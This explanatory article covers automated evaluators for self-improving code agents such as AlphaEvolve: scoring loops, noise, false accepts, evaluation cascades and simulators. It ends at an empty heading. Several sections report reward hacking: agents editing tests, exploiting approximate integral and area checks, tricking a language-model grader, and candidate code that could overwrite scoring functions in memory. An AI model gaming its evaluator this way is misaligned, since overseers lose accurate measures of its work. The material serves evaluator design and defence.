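# Automated evaluators for self-improving code agents: unit tests, simulators and metric design

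## How a code agent uses an automatic score to improve

A self-improving code agent is an AI system that repeatedly proposes changes to software and builds on those that score well. The software can be an outside program, such as a job scheduler or a search routine for a mathematics problem, or the agent's own source code. A large language model writes the changes, and an evaluator, which is a program or a fixed procedure, runs each proposed version and returns a score or a verdict. The people who build such a system usually write the evaluator, start the process and later look at the highest-scoring versions. They read very few of the proposals along the way, so flaws the evaluator misses end up in the code.

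In the 1980s, researchers bred programs by trial and selection under the name of genetic programming, mostly with random edits. The selection step still works in much the same way, but a language model proposes edits that a programmer might plausibly try, so the search wastes far fewer attempts.

### The propose-and-score loop

Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, introduce the loop with a puzzle about graphs. Take 50 points and connect as many pairs as possible with lines, without ever forming a triangle or a closed loop of four lines. The traditional method starts from a random drawing, adds or erases one line at a time, and keeps each change that raises the score. AlphaEvolve, the Google DeepMind agent that they applied to 67 mathematics problems, edits a program that produces the drawing:

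1. Pick a parent from the stored programs, favouring those with high scores.
2. Show the parent's code to a language model, along with any advice from the user, and ask for a modified version. This new version is the candidate.
3. Run the candidate and score what it produces. Here the score is the number of lines, minus a penalty for every triangle or four-line loop.
4. Store the candidate with its score, and return to step 1.

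A call to a language model takes far more computation than erasing a line, so each call has to achieve a lot. It often does, because many elegant mathematical objects can be generated by short programs. Georgiev and colleagues also let the candidates be search programs. The evaluator runs each one for a fixed time, say 100 seconds, and scores it by the best object it finds, so one model call can lead to a search of millions of drawings. AlphaEvolve typically needs thousands of model samples, whereas its predecessor FunSearch used millions.

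In step 1, some systems always extend the latest version. Others keep a large archive and sometimes extend weaker programs too, since a mediocre program may contain an idea that is useful in a later one.

### Changing a program and changing the agent

People use "self-improvement" for two rather different activities. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 108 methods, distinguishes them by what has changed after the task. When AlphaEvolve finds a faster algorithm, AlphaEvolve itself stays the same, so the survey counts this as task solving. An agent evolves, by this definition, only if it alters one of its own reusable parts (memory, tools, control code or model weights), uses the altered part in later work, and performs better as a result. The system in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) meets that definition. It rewrites its own Python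 code while the underlying language model stays fixed.

Scoring is easier when an agent improves an outside program than when it modifies itself. For an outside program, the evaluator can often directly measure what people want, such as running time or the number of lines in a drawing. Nobody has a comparably direct measure of how good an agent is at improving itself. Zhang and colleagues score their agents on ordinary coding tasks and explicitly assume that an agent that does better on those tasks will also be better at modifying its own code. A bad edit to the agent also does more damage than a bad edit to a sorting routine, because it affects every later proposal from that agent and its descendants.

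### Why a machine keeps the score, and why the score should repeat

Human review is the obvious alternative to an automatic score, but reviewers quickly become scarce. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer asked them in June 2025 to use AI to double their number of merged pull requests (proposed code changes that wait for approval). By April 2026, the volume of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold over early 2025 but the pool of reviewers had grown only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice the load. The share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed automatically rose from about 19% to about 84%. Much of the remaining human review was approval without comment, and the share of changes on which a reviewer commented fell from about 39%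 to about 21%.

That company still had a human developer behind the pull requests. An agent in a loop has no developer to hold it back, and its builders mostly don't try to have people do the scoring. Of the 108 methods that Zhou and colleagues surveyed, 99 learn from the results of running code and 5 from human judgments.

A machine score is also easier to repeat. Ideally an evaluator is deterministic, meaning that the same candidate always receives the same score. The loop compares a child with its parent and siblings, so if scores vary between runs, it promotes lucky candidates. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports 60,000 agent runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of bug-fixing tasks from real Python projects. An agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run was picked, and the standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even with the model's randomness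 setting at zero. A reported gain of two or three points may therefore be noise.

Selection makes the problem of noisy scores worse. Suppose 100 candidates are all as good as their parent, and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The top scorer will appear, on average, to beat the parent by almost 4 points. A loop that keeps the top scorer will therefore record steady progress even though the agent isn't improving.

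Engineers can remove much of the noise in the score by fixing the version of the code, the software environment, the command and the tests. Zhou and colleagues list the sources that remain, which are tests that pass and fail at random, outside services, changed dependencies, differences in hardware, and the agent's own random choices. The last is hard to avoid when the candidate is an agent built on a language model. The usual remedy is to run each task several times, which multiplies the computation needed. A deterministic evaluator can still be wrong, and if it accepts a bad change, it will do so every time, so the improvement loop can reliably exploit the error.

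### Proof and test evidence

The strictest rule for which changes to keep predates all of these systems. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that may rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite helps. The program holds a set of axioms that describe its hardware, its initial code, the known properties of its environment, and a utility function that defines success. A built-in searcher looks for a rewrite together with a proof that making it now yields more utility than leaving the code alone. Leaving the code alone includes the option of continuing to search and finding a better rewrite later, so the proof already takes the alternatives into account.

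The machine must reject every change it cannot prove is an improvement. Gödel's theorem implies that some improvements are unprovable, and others have proofs too long for any real computer to find. Agents built on language models face a more basic difficulty. Zhang and colleagues point out that a new testing tool may help an agent in one setup and hinder it in another, and that no proof can settle which will happen without restrictive assumptions. They replaced the proof with benchmark results, which makes the idea workable but removes the guarantee, because results on a benchmark's tasks don't prove that a change will help on other tasks.

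*Statistical Gödel Machines* (2025) takes a middle position by letting the agent propose any change but accepting only those that pass a separate statistical test. It also divides a fixed allowance for error among all the tests the system will ever run. With a total allowance of 5%, for instance, the first test might use 2.5%, the next 1.25%, and so on. If each test is valid, the chance of ever accepting a change that doesn't help stays below 5%. The demonstration consisted of only two attempts on an image-recognition task, one accepted and one rejected, and the bound applies only to the objective the designers specified.

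*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) takes a more radical approach and drops the test scores. Its agent writes seven variants of itself, reads their code, and merges the ideas that seem compatible, without trying any variant on a benchmark task. On 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, another set of software-repair tasks, it rose from 60.0% to 85.6%, while two systems that did use scores in the loop reached 86.7% and 88.3%. This is good evidence that an agent can improve a lot without benchmark scores to guide it. But the loop kept deterministic checks that new code compiles, loads, has the required interfaces and gets through a short trial of its main functions. These checks don't measure how well an agent solves problems; they only keep broken code from becoming the next parent. The agent's average over three benchmarks rose from 62.7%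 to 76.1% with the checks, but fell to 52.0% when Ren and colleagues removed them.

### What each kind of evaluator establishes

Evaluators differ in how much you can conclude from a pass. The table orders them roughly from the strongest conclusion to the weakest, though the middle rows could swap places in some cases.

| Evaluator | What it does | What a pass establishes | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
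| Proof checker | Verifies each step of a formal proof about the code | The stated property holds in every case the statement covers | Whether it is the right property |
| Exact check | Computes the desired property directly from the output | This output has the property | Other outputs |
| Unit tests | Compare results with expected answers on chosen inputs | The code gives those answers on those inputs | All other inputs |
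| Simulator | Imitates the system in which the code would run | The change helps in the imitation | Whether the real system behaves the same way |
| Benchmark | Grades an agent on a fixed set of tasks | A success rate on those tasks, within noise | Other tasks, and errors in the grading |
| Language-model review | Has a model read the code or the record of the work | The model judged it acceptable | Whether the model was right |

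Even a proof checker depends on someone writing the right statement to prove. Suppose an engineer asks for a proof that a sorting program always returns its items in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies that statement, because the engineer forgot to require that the output contain the same items as the input. Schmidhuber's machine has the same dependence, because its proofs are relative to the axioms and utility function it received at the start. For many goals, including "a better coding agent", nobody knows how to write the statement.

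Exact checks are often exact only for a simplified version of the requirement. For example, Georgiev and colleagues sometimes needed a function to be positive everywhere, but a program can test that only at a finite number of points. They saw AlphaEvolve exploit such gaps between the check and the requirement, and they call this a "cheating phenomenon".

The table's order does not reflect usefulness. *The Verification Horizon* (Alibaba's Qwen Team, 2026) compares evaluators by cost, by how much of the user's intention they capture, and by how well they withstand an agent optimising against them. Unit tests are cheap and fairly hard to game, but they capture only a small part of what the user wants. Language-model judges are cheap and capture more, but a strong agent can learn to exploit them. Expert human review captures intention well and is hard to game, but it is expensive.

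### False accepts and false rejects

An evaluator can pass a bad change (a false accept) or fail a good one (a false reject). Which error matters more depends on how rare good changes are, and in most searches they are rare.

Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 changes, of which 20 are real improvements. The evaluator accepts 95% of the good changes and 5% of the bad ones (its false-accept rate). It therefore accepts 19 good changes and 49 of the 980 bad ones, so only 28% of the 68 accepted changes are good. If the false-accept rate fell to 0.5%, the evaluator would accept the same 19 good changes but only about 5 bad ones, and the good share would rise to about 79%. Accepting all 20 good changes while leaving the false-accept rate at 5% would raise the share only to 29%.

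In general, if a fraction $p$ of the proposals is good, and the evaluator passes a fraction $t$ of the good ones and $f$ of the bad ones, then

$$\text{share of accepted changes that are good} = \frac{tp}{tp + f(1-p)}.$$

The filter in the example raises the share of good changes from 2% to 28%, but more computing power won't raise it further. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, showed that false accepts cap what repeated sampling can achieve at any budget. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for how fast a system approaches the cap. By that formula, if the system in the example chooses at random among the changes the evaluator accepts, 50 proposals give it a 27% chance of ending up with a good change, and the other 950 add less than one percentage point.

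$p$ falls as an agent improves and the easy gains run out. If only 2 changes in 1,000 are good, the same evaluator keeps about 2 good changes and 50 bad ones, so the share of kept changes that are good drops to 4%. An evaluator that was adequate in the first week of a run may accept mostly bad changes by the tenth, even if its error rates stay the same.

Adding a second check works if the two make different mistakes. Two independent checks with the error rates above would bring the good share to 88%. But real checks tend to fail on the same cases. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems were each accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges. Another judge would usually make the same mistake on such an answer.

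False rejects usually do less harm than false accepts, because the agent can propose something similar later. Retrying does not help when the false reject is systematic. For example, the Qwen Team found tests whose expected output included a typo from the original project, so a correct solution would fail them every time.

### When the score becomes the target

The arithmetic above treats the 5% false-accept rate as a constant. In a real loop the rate drifts, because the agent builds on whatever passed before, including bad changes. Goodhart's law describes the general pattern: a measure loses its value as a measure once people or programs start aiming at it. The agent sees and optimises a proxy score, a stand-in for the quality its designers want, so it tends to find changes that raise the score without improving that quality.

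The effect can be subtle. He and colleagues checked whether developers had met the company's target by splitting their work into smaller changes, but found that the median change had grown from 35 lines to 61. Even so, the official count recorded the rise in output but not the decline in human review.

A more serious form of this problem in code agents is reward hacking, which means raising the score without doing the intended work. The term comes from reinforcement learning, where a model may learn an unintended solution that earns a high reward. The Qwen Team treat reward hacking as a special case of the false accept. Ordinary false accepts happen because the tests check too little, whereas in reward hacking the agent's own actions produce the pass, for example by looking up the published fix or editing the tests. In its 2025 discussion of cheating on evaluations, the US National Institute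 of Standards and Technology (NIST) says that a measurement's validity depends on whether the solution violates the evaluator's intent, regardless of the model's motives. If an agent deletes a failing test, its score is therefore invalid whether it did so in order to pass or because it misread the task.

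## AlphaEvolve: a scoring function and a cascade of tests

AlphaEvolve works only on problems where someone can write a program to grade the answers. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), who introduced the system in the white paper *AlphaEvolve*, call this both an advantage and a limitation, because automatic grading filters out the language model's wrong suggestions but excludes tasks that need manual experiments. Google has also used the agent on its own infrastructure, including its data-centre scheduler, but evaluator errors are easier to spot in mathematics, because mathematicians can often prove a limit on the possible score and notice when a candidate exceeds it.

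### What the user supplies

The user writes a function, $h$, that takes a candidate and returns one or more numbers, where higher is better. This is usually a Python function called `evaluate`, and it can be very short. If the goal is to find the largest graph with some property, `evaluate` runs the candidate to get a graph, checks the property, and returns the graph's size. For other tasks, it may train a machine-learning model and measure its accuracy.

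The user also provides a starting program and puts special comment lines around the parts that AlphaEvolve may change. The rest of the code stays fixed and connects the changing parts to `evaluate`. The starting program must be complete, but it can be as crude as a function that returns a constant.

`evaluate` is normally outside the marked blocks, so the language model can't edit it to raise a score. The model's prompt includes the scores of earlier programs, and often their output, so an informative evaluator also helps the model write the next proposal.

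### FunSearch and its limits

AlphaEvolve grew out of FunSearch, an earlier Google DeepMind system. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) describes how FunSearch pairs a language model with a systematic evaluator, because language models sometimes produce plausible but false statements. FunSearch found new solutions to the cap set problem, which asks how many points you can choose in a certain kind of grid without three of them falling on a line. It also found better rules for packing items into bins.

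FunSearch evolved a single Python function of 10 to 20 lines to optimize one metric, and each evaluation had to finish within 20 minutes on one CPU. AlphaEvolve can change a file of several hundred lines in any programming language, optimize several metrics, and evaluate one candidate for hours on many machines at once.

AlphaEvolve can use slow evaluations because it needs far fewer model samples than FunSearch did. Novikov and colleagues consider about 100 compute-hours per candidate feasible. At that rate, evaluating 1,000 candidates would take 100,000 compute-hours, compared with 100 million for a million candidates.

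### Quick tests first

Most candidates aren't worth 100 hours of evaluation, and some don't even run. AlphaEvolve can try each new program on a small scale first to catch the faulty ones. The user can also add sets of test cases of increasing difficulty, and a candidate reaches the next set only if it has done well enough on all the earlier ones. Novikov and colleagues call this an evaluation cascade, also known as staged evaluation.

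Some desirable traits, such as the white paper's example of a program's simplicity, are hard to measure with code. The user can have a language model grade each candidate on these traits, and either add the grade to the other scores or discard candidates that fall short. These grades introduce errors of their own. When Georgiev and colleagues built a cheap language model into one of their experiments, the highest-scoring candidates were those that tricked it into revealing the answer.

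When a test needs a lot of computation, AlphaEvolve can spread the work for one candidate over many machines. The total computation stays the same, but results arrive sooner, which matters because each generation builds on the last. If every evaluation took 100 hours on a single machine, 15 successive changes would take about two months. A hundred machines could finish them in less than a day.

### What a cascade saves and what it loses

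The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the agent proposes 1,000 candidates. All of them get a 10-second test, the best 300 get a 10-minute test, and the best 30 of those get the full 100-hour test.

| Stage | Candidates | Time for each | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick run | 1,000 | 10 seconds | 3 |
| Medium test | 300 | 10 minutes | 50 |
| Full test | 30 | 100 hours | 3,000 |
| All stages | | | 3,053 |

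Giving every candidate the full test would take 100,000 hours, or about 33 times as much. In general, if $N$ candidates enter, the three stages cost $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$ per candidate, and the two filters let through fractions $s_1$ and $s_2$, then

$$\text{total cost} = N\,(c_1 + s_1 c_2 + s_1 s_2 c_3).$$

The last term accounts for 98% of the total time in the example. Making the quick run ten times faster would save less than three hours, while letting 60 candidates into the full test instead of 30 would nearly double the total.

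A cascade also rejects some good candidates. If the first filter keeps a good candidate with probability 0.95, and the second keeps a good candidate that reaches it with probability 0.90, the probability that a good candidate reaches the full test is 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855. Together the two filters reject 14.5% of the good candidates, and each further stage adds to the loss.

This trade-off is usually worthwhile. If 20 of the 1,000 candidates are real improvements, about 17 of them reach the full test. Without filters, the same 3,053 hours would be enough to fully test 30 random candidates, and on average fewer than one would be an improvement.

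It is hard to check how many good candidates a cascade rejects, though. In the example, the filters reject 970 candidates, of which about 3 are good. If the engineer gave rejected candidates the full test in random order, they would have to test about 240 on average to find one of those 3, which would take about 24,000 hours. Checking whether programs already known to be good pass the filters takes much less time.

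The losses are also probably systematic. An algorithm with a long setup phase will do badly in a 10-second test, however good it is on large problems, and the first filter will reject it every time the agent proposes it. A user who cares about large problems should therefore make the early tests resemble them, even if the tests become somewhat slower.

### Scores that reward partial progress

A search improves faster when the score distinguishes a near miss from a poor attempt. For example, Georgiev and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve to arrange seven infinitely long cylinders of equal radius so that each one touches all the others. Two cylinders of radius 1 touch exactly when their central axes are 2 apart, so the researchers squared the difference between 2 and the actual distance for every pair, then added up the results. Counting the pairs that touch would have given the search less guidance,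 because most small adjustments leave that count unchanged. AlphaEvolve brought the sum of squares down to roughly $10^{-23}$ in two hours. With eight cylinders it got stuck at 0.003, which suggests that eight may be impossible.

Novikov and colleagues also found that scoring programs on additional metrics often improved results on the main one, even when the user cared only about that one. They tentatively suggest that programs that do well on different metrics tend to work in different ways, and that the language model proposes a wider range of new programs when its prompt contains a variety of good ones. For instance, one sorting program might be fastest on short lists and another on lists that are almost in order. If the search used only average speed, it might drop both in favour of a program that is moderately fast on all lists. With separate scores it can keep both, and the model may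 find a way to combine them.

The white paper qualifies this explanation with "perhaps" and reports no experiment that tests it. The observed benefit could also have a simpler cause, such as extra metrics that happen to reward partial progress.

### Matrix multiplication: rounding first, then checking

AlphaEvolve's best-known result of 2025 concerns the number of multiplications needed to multiply two matrices (rectangular tables of numbers). The ordinary method needs 8 multiplications for a pair of 2 × 2 matrices. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that needs 7, and applying it twice handles 4 × 4 matrices with 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications.

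Each method of this kind corresponds to a way of writing a fixed three-dimensional table of numbers, called a tensor, as a sum of simple terms. The number of terms, known as the rank, equals the number of multiplications, so researchers can look for a faster method by looking for a shorter sum.

The candidates in this experiment were search programs. Each started from random numbers and adjusted them little by little until the terms added up to the right tensor. The evaluator chose several matrix sizes and put each candidate through a cascade of tests, running it from many random starting points (seeds). For each size, it recorded the lowest rank the candidate reached and the share of seeds that reached it.

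The share of seeds matters because the rank is a whole number that rarely changes. Suppose one program reaches rank 49 from 2 of 20 seeds and another from 11. Their ranks are the same, but the second program is the better parent, and scoring the share of seeds lets the search favor it. Using many seeds also makes it less likely that a program is chosen because of one lucky start.

A numerical search tends to end with values like 0.4999998, and a sum of such terms only approximately equals the target. A slightly wrong method is of little use as a mathematical result, and its errors can grow with repeated use. The evaluator therefore rounded every value to the nearest whole or half number. Computers can add and multiply small numbers of this kind without rounding error, so the evaluator could check whether the result equaled the target exactly.

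This strictness means that a correct method using a value of one third would fail, because rounding would change that value. Novikov and colleagues accepted this limitation and asked for near-integer solutions in the prompt. The evolved program included a penalty for values far from whole or half numbers, so the search came to produce answers that were still correct after rounding.

AlphaEvolve reduced the lowest known number of scalar multiplications needed to multiply matrices of 14 different sizes. It lowered the number for a 3 × 4 matrix times a 4 × 7 matrix from 66 to 63, but matched the existing record of 23 for 3 × 3 matrices. For 4 × 4 matrices with complex entries, it found a method that uses 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's, after a chain of 15 changes to the starting program.

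Saving one multiplication in 49 matters because the saving compounds. You can treat a large matrix as a 4 × 4 arrangement of smaller blocks, apply the method to the blocks, and repeat inside each block. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix allows six rounds of this, which cuts the number of multiplications by about 12%. The comparison with Strassen depends on the method working on blocks. Novikov and colleagues note that 4 × 4 methods with fewer than 49 multiplications were already known, but those don't work on blocks. A known 47-multiplication method does, but only in an arithmetic with two numbers, 0 and 1.

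### When the checker was only approximate

Many of the 67 problems that Georgiev and colleagues tried involve curves, areas and continuous functions. These don't reduce to whole and half numbers, so a computer usually approximates them. In at least two cases, AlphaEvolve exploited the approximation.

The first was also the first problem they attempted. They wanted a function that overlaps as much as possible with shifted copies of itself. In symbols, they wanted to maximise

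$$\frac{\min_{0\le t\le 1}\int f(x)\,f(x+t)\,dx}{\left(\int |f(x)|\,dx\right)^2}.$$

AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and the evaluator estimated the integrals numerically. A numerical estimate uses the function's values at a limited number of points, so it can miss what happens in between. AlphaEvolve always produced a wildly irregular function that exploited this, and its scores were impossibly high, since an existing proof shows that the true value can't exceed 0.411.

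Georgiev and colleagues say that if they tried again, they would allow only step functions, which stay constant over intervals of a fixed width. The integrals then become sums. The overlap is linear between a finite number of shifts, so its minimum must occur at one of those shifts or at an end of the range, and the evaluator can check them all. They had already used step functions on several related problems, where AlphaEvolve improved on the records.

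The second problem was to find the smallest share of all possible triangles that a graph can contain, given its share of all possible edges. Mathematicians already know the answer, which is a curve, and Georgiev and colleagues wanted to see whether AlphaEvolve could rediscover it. AlphaEvolve had to supply 100 graphs (strictly, mathematical objects that stand for very large graphs). Each graph gave one point on a chart, with its share of edges on one axis and its share of triangles on the other. The evaluator joined neighbouring points with straight lines, measured the area underneath, and gave a better score to a smaller area.

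AlphaEvolve soon reported an area smaller than the one under the true curve. Parts of the true curve bulge upwards, so a straight line between two points on such a part runs below it, through combinations of edges and triangles that no graph can have. AlphaEvolve had spaced its points to cut off as much of each bulge as possible. Its graphs were all real, but the evaluator was wrong to fill the gaps between their points with straight lines.

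The repair relied on two facts that hold for every graph. Removing edges never creates triangles, and raising the share of edges by some amount raises the share of triangles by at most three times that amount. Suppose AlphaEvolve supplies a graph with an edge share of 0.60 and a triangle share of 0.20. The minimum triangle share is then at most 0.20 at an edge share of 0.59, and at most 0.23 at an edge share of 0.61. The new evaluator drew its boundary only from these guaranteed values, so it could overstate the area but never understate it. With that change, AlphaEvolve converged on the correct curve.

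This kind of check is called conservative because its errors always count against the candidate. The search has no false accepts to exploit, but the check undervalues some good candidates.

In both cases the scores revealed the error because they were better than a theorem allows for any valid candidate. On an open problem with no proven limit, the same scores might have looked like a discovery.

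An unexpected score can also come from the researchers' own mistake rather than a fault in the evaluator. In a problem about polynomials, Georgiev and colleagues expected AlphaEvolve to be able to rule out certain values, but it consistently ruled out fewer. When they looked at the polynomials it had used, they realised they had overlooked a condition in the problem. They corrected their conjecture, and another mathematician later proved the two new inequalities in it.

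### Building exactness in from the start

On other problems Georgiev and colleagues saw the danger in advance.

| Problem | Weakness of a simple check | Their precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Find where a function last changes sign | Ordinary computer arithmetic can misplace the point | A second, slower checker that works in exact fractions |
| Make seven cylinders touch | Nearly parallel cylinders can exploit small numerical errors | Every contact must lie inside a cube of side 100 |
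| Put many points on many lines | Rounding can place a point on a line that it narrowly misses | Whole-number coordinates for points, and fractions for the slopes and positions of lines |
| Move the largest possible solid around two corners | Standard geometry software builds up errors over thousands of steps | Count only small cells that provably stay inside the corridor throughout |

These precautions reduce speed or generality. For example, some arrangements of points and lines can't exist on a whole-number grid, so AlphaEvolve could not find them. In the problem about moving a solid, the strict count gave a guaranteed minimum volume of 1.81, while a looser estimate was 1.84. The strict figure still beat the two earlier candidates, whose estimated volumes were about 1.74 and 1.77.

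A common compromise is to search with a fast check and apply a strict one at the end. Georgiev and colleagues did this for the kissing number problem, which asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one without overlapping. They tolerated tiny overlaps during the search. Once the total overlap was small enough, a mathematical argument showed that an arrangement with no overlap must exist close by. AlphaEvolve used this method to raise the record in 11 dimensions from 592 spheres to 593. The method works as long as the fast check is nearly right. If the fast check has a large loophole, the search may produce only candidates that fail the strict one.

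Even an exact check covers only the cases it runs. One problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad asks for the smallest number of rectangular tiles that cover an $n \times n$ grid except for one square in each row and column. Georgiev and colleagues asked for a program that works for every $n$, but scored it only when $n$ was a perfect square, such as 25 or 36. The scores were correct, and AlphaEvolve found the optimal tiling for perfect squares, but its performance on other sizes was erratic.

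Establishing a result for all cases requires a proof. AlphaEvolve found a pattern for Kakeya sets, which are sets of points that contain a line in every direction, but the evaluator had tested it only on a list of prime numbers. For the three-dimensional version, Google's reasoning system Deep Think wrote a proof, and AlphaProof, another Google system, translated it into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The four-dimensional proof was too difficult for AlphaProof, so the mathematicians checked it by hand.

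### What Google asks of its customers' evaluators

On 9 July, Beyer (2026) announced in *We're rolling out AlphaEvolve widely to solve Google Cloud customers' hardest problems* that AlphaEvolve was available to all of Google's cloud customers. Google provides the language models, the store of programs and the software that assembles the prompts. According to Google Cloud's *Logical flow and architecture of the Cloud AlphaEvolve agent*, customers must design and build the evaluator because the right metrics depend on their business.

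Estimates of how much work that involves vary widely. Georgiev and colleagues usually needed no more than a few hours to set up a mathematical problem. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of AlphaEvolve users, experts worked for many months to discover the hidden constraints and the scoring that led to valid solutions. Both accounts may be right, since writing a first evaluator can be quick and finding the requirements it lacks can take much longer. InfoQ (2026) warned customers about the same problem, citing code that runs fast but is subtly wrong in ways the tests don't catch.

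Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference* contains more specific advice:

- The evaluator should be deterministic.
- Higher must mean better. A customer who wants a short response time submits it as a negative number, so that 42.5 milliseconds becomes −42.5.
- Scores should ideally be continuous, because a plain pass or fail gives the search too little direction.
- Three to five metrics are enough.
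- Before the first run, the customer should feed the evaluator deliberately broken programs, to confirm that it catches errors, survives infinite loops and returns very low scores.
- The evaluator should stop any candidate after 30 minutes at most and give it a severe penalty, such as −100,000.

The limit on metrics relates to the service's ability to draw parents from the Pareto frontier, the set of programs that no other program matches or beats on every metric. This set is usually small when there are two metrics, but with twenty, almost every program is the best at some combination of them, so being in the set is weak evidence of quality.

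The time limits make staged evaluation almost unavoidable for a large search. An experiment can run for up to seven days with up to 30 candidates in progress at once. If each evaluation took the full half hour, the service could test about 10,000 candidates. To reach the maximum of 100,000, a customer would have to keep the average evaluation below about three minutes.

Google also tells customers to inspect each candidate's code before running it and to reject any that uses certain Python functions, including `eval`, `exec`, `getattr` and `setattr`. These let a program run text as code or access other parts of the software by name. The language model can't edit the evaluator's source, but a candidate running in the same process could use such functions to replace the scoring code in memory. Banning them doesn't fully prevent this, since an ordinary Python assignment can also replace a function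 in another module. It is safer to run the candidate in a separate process that can only return its answer, and to compute the score somewhere the candidate can't access.

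## Google's data-centre scheduler: scoring code in a simulator

When Google used AlphaEvolve to improve its job scheduler, it scored the candidate rules in a simulator of its data centres. A rule for placing jobs is harder to score than a graph or a matrix method because its value depends on thousands of machines and on jobs that arrive over weeks. Testing every candidate on live machines would be slow and risky.

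### Matching jobs to machines

Google's scheduler, Borg, assigns each incoming job to a machine. Each job needs a certain amount of processing power (CPU) and memory. If a machine runs out of memory while half of its CPUs are idle, no further job fits, and those CPUs are stranded.

Borg gives each suitable machine a priority score and, subject to some other objectives, sends the job to the machine with the highest one. Novikov and colleagues started AlphaEvolve from the scoring function that Google was already using, and it found this replacement:

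$$\text{score} = -\left(c + m + \frac{m}{c} + \frac{c}{m}\right)$$

Here $c$ is the share of the machine's free CPU that the job would take, and $m$ is the share of its free memory. Suppose a job needs 4 CPUs and 16 GB of memory, and two machines have room for it:

| Machine | Free before | $c$ | $m$ | Score | Free afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 CPUs, 32 GB | 0.50 | 0.50 | −3.00 | 4 CPUs, 16 GB |
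| B | 5 CPUs, 64 GB | 0.80 | 0.25 | −4.56 | 1 CPU, 48 GB |

The job goes to machine A. On machine B, it would leave 48 GB of memory and only one CPU free, and most of that memory would probably be stranded.

The two fractions in the formula cause most of this difference. They add up to 2 when the job takes equal shares of CPU and memory, and to more as the shares become less equal. The other two terms give higher scores to machines with plenty of room. A machine with 40 free CPUs and 160 GB would score −2.2 and rank above machine A. Best fit, a common packing rule, does the opposite and fills the fullest machine first. The formula is tailored to Google's workloads and capacity, so it may not suit another company's data centres.

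### From old snapshots to the live fleet

The simulator scored candidates on historical snapshots of the jobs and machine capacity across Google's fleet. Novikov and colleagues then tested the best formula on recent workloads that AlphaEvolve had never been scored on. It beat the existing function there too, so Google rolled it out to the entire fleet. Measurements after the rollout showed it recovered, on average, 0.7% of Google's computing resources, which would otherwise have been stranded. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that the formula had been in use for over a year by May 2025.

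Novikov and colleagues made a good choice by using recent workloads for the held-out test. Recent data shows whether the formula had fitted quirks of the old snapshots and whether it still works after the mix of jobs has changed. Setting aside a random part of the old snapshots would have shown only the first.

*Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure* (2026), a survey, lists several projects that score candidates in simulators or test harnesses. Only some report checks on a real cluster, and only AlphaEvolve reports use in production.

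The white paper says that the measurements confirmed the simulator's results, but it doesn't give the gain that the simulator predicted, so readers can't tell how closely the two agreed. It also doesn't explain how Google estimated the resources that the old function would have stranded. If Google simply compared stranded resources before and after deployment, a change in the mix of jobs could have shifted the result by more than 0.7%.

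### Limiting what a bad formula can do

Borg first finds the available machines with enough CPU and memory for a job, and the formula only ranks those machines. Even a formula that returned random numbers would never send a job to a machine without enough memory. Novikov and colleagues call the resulting decisions "effectively correct by construction". The simulator therefore has to measure only efficiency, because a bad formula could still waste capacity across the whole fleet.

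Google also preferred a short formula to a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. The formula performed better, and engineers can read it, predict what it will do and debug it.

This restriction meant that AlphaEvolve could find only improvements that depend on a job's and a machine's CPU and memory. Google Research's *Solving virtual machine puzzles* describes another ranking method for Borg, which also uses predictions of how long each virtual machine will run. It favours hosts whose virtual machines should all finish at about the same time, so that more hosts become completely empty. A formula limited to CPU and memory cannot rank hosts this way, no matter how accurate the simulator is.

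### Three tasks scored on the real thing

Google also used AlphaEvolve on three tasks where it could run or verify the actual code or circuit.

One task involved a kernel (a small program that runs on an accelerator chip) that multiplies matrices when Google trains its Gemini models. The kernel splits large matrices into tiles, and the best tile size depends on the matrices' shapes and the details of the chip. AlphaEvolve wrote rules for choosing the tile size, and the evaluator timed the kernel on real TPUs, Google's AI chips. Novikov and colleagues collected matrix shapes from the kernel's users, let AlphaEvolve optimise on half of them and kept the rest for testing.

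The kernel ran 23% faster on average than with the experts' rules, and Gemini's training time fell by 1%. These figures are consistent if the kernel had taken up about 5% of training time. Novikov and colleagues don't report the speed-up on the held-back shapes separately, so it's unclear whether AlphaEvolve's rules did better on the shapes it had optimised them for.

Changing the tile size doesn't change the mathematical operation, so a bad rule could only make the kernel slower. Evaluation is harder when an agent may rewrite the whole kernel, and agents have gamed some of the harnesses built for that task.

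In the second task, AlphaEvolve edited the design of an arithmetic circuit inside a TPU to reduce the circuit's area and power use. A mistake in a manufactured chip is very costly, so the final proposal had to pass verification that the circuit still worked correctly. AlphaEvolve removed some unnecessary bits, and the TPU's designers confirmed that the change was safe. Software used later in the design process found the same simplification independently, so the finished chip would probably have had it even without AlphaEvolve.

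The third task was to speed up low-level code that a compiler had generated for attention, the core computation in most language models. Edits to this code could easily change its results, so the evaluator ran every candidate and the original on random inputs and compared the outputs. But if a bug affects only one input in 1,000, 100 random tests will miss it about 90% of the time. Human experts therefore examined the final version and confirmed it was correct for all possible inputs. They had to study only this version so closely because the random tests had screened the rest. The attention kernel became 32% faster, and the code that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs became 15% faster.

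### How a simulator picks the wrong winner

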